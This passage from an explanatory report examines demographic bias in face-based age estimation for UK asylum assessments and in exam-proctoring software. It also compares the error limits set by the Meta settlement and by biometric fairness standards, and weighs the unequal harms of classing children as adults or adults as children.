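An experiment could separate the effect of the camera from the effect of a person's condition on arrival. Staff could photograph each new arrival twice on the same day, once with the ordinary camera and once with good equipment, then take another photograph with the good equipment three months later. The difference between the two first-day age estimates would show the effect of the camera. The difference between the estimates from the two good photographs, after allowing for three months of real ageing, would show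 how much rest and regular meals lower the estimate. Neither comparison requires knowing anyone's true age, but measuring the remaining error does, and people without documents may have no reliable record of it.

In the leaked results, the best of the seven algorithms judged 17-year-olds to be over 18 on average and made larger errors on females than on males. The average error for males from sub-Saharan Africa was double that of other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. An overestimate of that size would put a 14-year-old girl's age at 18.6. People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025, so the software was least accurate for the people most likely to be assessed with it.

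The government has since chosen the German firm Cognitec as its supplier, but the leaked report does not make clear whether Cognitec's algorithm was the best. Lighthouse Reports therefore also analysed NIST's results for the version that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The software judged more than a third of 16-year-olds to be 18 or over in office portraits, and more than two-thirds in border webcam pictures. (Jha attributes the second figure to the leaked report, but it comes from NIST's photographs.) Across NIST's collections, the software judged more than half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa to be over 18, compared with less than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe.

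On office portraits, the software was more likely to mistake girls for adults, but on border pictures it was more likely to mistake boys. A test on office portraits would therefore have led the Home Office to take extra care with the wrong sex at the border.

These figures overstate how often children would be taken for adults if officers used the software as the guide describes, because they count every estimate of 18 or more, whereas the official standard is *significantly* over 18. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but would not remove the regional gap. West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as East European ones to be taken for adults with a threshold of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a threshold of 24. The guide does not name a threshold for asylum cases.

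Decisions also depend on how officers respond to the estimates. In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement. The software could help if a low estimate made officers reconsider a child they had taken for an adult, but it would do harm if a high estimate persuaded them to drop their doubts that someone was an adult. The Home Office has not published a comparison of officers' decisions about the same people with and without the software, which would show whether the plan protects more children.

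The software is not yet in use. In July 2025, a minister told the UK Parliament that it could be fully integrated during 2026 if tests went well. The guide moved the start to 2027, with testing throughout 2026, and this timetable was unchanged in early November. The National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, is to review the tests independently. Two scientists from the Home Office's former advisory committee on age assessment told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had consulted them before the department dissolved the committee. The campaign group Foxglove accuses the Home Secretary of refusing to publish the official impact assessments (*Email Shabana Mahmood*, 2026).

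### Exam monitoring

Many universities have used software that monitors students through their webcams during online exams. It flags a recording for review when, for example, it stops detecting the student's face, detects a second face, or estimates that the student keeps looking away. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined results from such software for 357 students in four courses at an American university. The software flagged Black students and students with darker skin more often than others, and women with the darkest skin most often.

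Face detection failures are the most likely explanation. If a webcam underexposes a student's face, the detector may sometimes lose it, and the software will then treat the student as absent. Head-pose errors could also contribute, as in driver monitoring, by making a student who is facing the screen appear to look away. Dooley and colleagues' tests of commercial detectors match only part of the pattern, because those detectors did worse on darker skin but also on men. The exam software may use a different detector, or hair and lighting at home may have mattered more.

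The researchers compared the flags but could not inspect the software to find out which component had raised them. They also had no independent record of who had cheated, so they could not calculate a false positive rate. The sample of 357 probably included few women with the darkest skin, so the size of their disadvantage is uncertain. To find the cause, a university could ask volunteers to sit a mock exam and follow the same script of movements, first in good light and then in poor light. Any difference in flags between groups would come from the software or the pictures rather than from the students' behaviour.

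Even without that experiment, the study shows which students the finished system flagged to instructors, which a laboratory test cannot show. Flagged students may have to explain their behaviour even though a flag is not a finding of cheating, and an instructor who expects the software to be right may watch the recording with suspicion.

### Pass marks in settlements and standards

Some recent rules set numerical limits on acceptable error. The best known is Meta's $17 billion settlement with the attorneys general of 47 US states, the District of Columbia and four territories, which covers Facebook and Instagram. The California Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (26 August 2026), described it as a proposal that still needed court approval. A federal judge entered the judgment the same day, according to ComplexDiscovery's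 *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, reproduces the clauses on accuracy. They limit the false positive rate, here the share of minors whom an age check accepts as 18 or over. For products that Meta buys in, the limits after one year are 10% at ages 16 and 17 and 3% at ages 13 to 15. For Meta's own methods, they are 14% and 7% after one year, then 10% and 5% after two. (EFF's summary gives 3% as the final limit for both kinds, but the clause says 5% for Meta's own.)

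Each limit applies to the age band as a whole, and the clause sets no separate limits for girls, boys or any ethnic group. Suppose a method accepts 5% of 16- and 17-year-olds in a group that makes up 90% of that age band, and 55% in the remaining group. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10%, so the method would pass even though it wrongly accepts most minors in the smaller group. The clause also excludes minors who get past the check through deception, so the share of teenagers who end up with adult accounts could be higher than 10%. It sets no limit on the share of adults wrongly classified as minors.

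| Rule | Limit | Whom it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Meta settlement | 10% false positives at ages 16–17 and 3% or 5% at 13–15, in the final stage | Everyone in the age band, on average |
| Australian trial | MAE between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average | Each skin-type group, with products pooled |
| IEEE 2089.1 (online age checks) | 1% for differences in error between groups | Each group, but the meaning of 1% is unclear |
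| ISO/IEC 27566-1 (age assurance) | Consistent performance, with no figure in the trial's summary | Diverse populations, in general terms |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 (biometrics) | No single fairness score | Error rates for each group, at one threshold |

The testers in Australia had planned to use a standard from IEEE, an international engineering body, but could not tell whether its 1% limit meant one percentage point, one per cent of the average error, or something else. Two groups with false positive rates of 5.0% and 5.5% would pass on the first reading, because the rates differ by half a percentage point. They would fail on the second, because that difference is about 10% of their average. The Age Check Certification Scheme used the four-fifths rule instead, and IEEE has agreed to clarify the text.

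ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers demographic variation in biometric systems and is most often applied to face recognition. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) explains that the standard recommends using one threshold for everyone and calculating error rates separately for each group. Some researchers instead choose the best threshold for each group, which makes a system look fairer than it will be for an operator who has only one threshold. Öztürk and colleagues note that testers who follow the standard report the differences and ratios between groups, but that it prescribes no single measure of fairness. Because it is a rule for reporting results, a buyer cannot use it to determine whether a product is good enough.

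### Fairness measures that disagree

The standard's caution is well founded. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) presents research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, who conclude that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. In *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, Fime similarly says that different measures can lead to different conclusions. Fime sells testing services and so has an interest in more elaborate tests, but the basic claim fits NIST's results for age software, where the gap between the sexes often widened by one measure and narrowed by another.

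A second paper with a similar title, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), is much weaker evidence. Alsayed tested two face recognition models on a public photo collection that had no demographic labels, and formed four groups from the first letter of each person's name. On Alsayed's proposed disagreement index, where 0 means the fairness measures agree completely, the reported values were between 0.99 and 1.14.

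In the paper, accuracy was highest and the rates of both kinds of error were lowest for people with names from A to F. The other three groups ranked in the same order on every measure.

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The high index may come mostly from comparing accuracy, where higher is better, directly with error rates, where lower is better. Alsayed's formula gives an index of about 0.9 when applied to these figures that way, but about 0.02 when accuracy is first converted into an error rate.

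### A blocked adult and a child treated as an adult

None of these pass marks is weighted by type of mistake, though one type can do far more harm than the other. If Meta's check classifies an adult as a minor, the adult gets a teenager's account, which is limited to two hours a day and, except for messages, blocked between midnight and 6 am. The adult can appeal, and Meta has to explain its decision. If officers judge a child seeking asylum to be an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and may face detention and removal. The child also loses safeguards in the asylum claim, such as having a responsible adult at the interview.

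If an official can put even a rough weight on the two harms, the best rule follows from the probability p that the person is a child. Treating the person as an adult does less expected harm only when

p < H(adult) / (H(adult) + H(child))

where H(child) is the harm of treating a child as an adult and H(adult) is the harm of treating an adult as a child. If the first is nine times as great, officials should treat someone as an adult only when the chance that the person is a child is below 10%.

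If the software's errors differ between groups, the same estimate means different things under this rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that people estimated to be 21 have an average true age of 21 in group A and 19 in group B, with a standard deviation of 3 years in both. The chance that someone with this estimate is under 18 is then 16% in A and 37% in B. For that chance to fall to 10%, the estimate would have to be about 22 in A and 24 in B. An officer who sees only an estimate of 21 cannot know this, and neither can the Home Office unless it has true ages for enough people from each group, photographed in the same conditions.

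When officers give someone the benefit of the doubt and treat them as a child, a local authority reassesses the case, so an adult placed among children has a fair chance of being found. A child whom officers treat as an adult is reassessed only if somebody challenges the decision. The refugee organisations counted at least 326 children wrongly treated as adults in the second half of 2025, excluding those who found nobody to take up their case.
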